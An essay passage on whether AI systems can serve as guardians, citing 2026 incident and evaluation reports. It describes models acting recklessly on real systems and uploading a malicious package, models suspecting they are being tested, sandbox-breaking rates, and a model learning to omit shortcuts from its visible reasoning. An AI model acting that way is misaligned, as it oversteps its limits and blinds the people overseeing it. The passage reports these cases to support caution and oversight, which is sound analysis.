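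In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything.

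A guardian with the same weakness would be dangerous even if it meant well. It might treat a real attack as an exercise, or real people as part of a simulation. It might also behave better whenever it suspected a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when the institute tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Its good behavior in those tests is therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave with real power.

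The newer model did improve on one measure. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened test environment and counted how often they used files or passwords from outside it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the rate was 39 percent for Claude Mythos 5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2. That is a large improvement for a tool that people supervise. But if a guardian had 100 independent opportunities to break its limits, a 3.1 percent rate would give it about a 96 percent chance of doing so at least once.

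Supervision can fail when training teaches an AI system to leave out evidence that its supervisors need. One of the best ways to check a system is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts. While training a Gemini model, Google accidentally penalized it when its written reasoning mentioned taking a shortcut. The penalty taught the model to omit such mentions. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google reported that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

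These failures are a strong reason not to make a current AI system a guardian, but a much weaker reason not to give AI narrow jobs. A program that compares DNA orders with a database doesn't need internet access, passwords or the ability to write software. If it makes a mistake, a person can check the order. The risk grows as people connect such programs to one another and give them more freedom to act, which companies have strong commercial reasons to do.

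Some developers have begun to slow down voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

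Yudkowsky did not expect this kind of human oversight in 1999, when he thought nobody could hold AI back for long. But its effect may be tiny. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and its competitors have not stopped. Gaining the one or two years Buterin had in mind would require nearly every large computing center in the world to stop at about the same time, which no single company can arrange.
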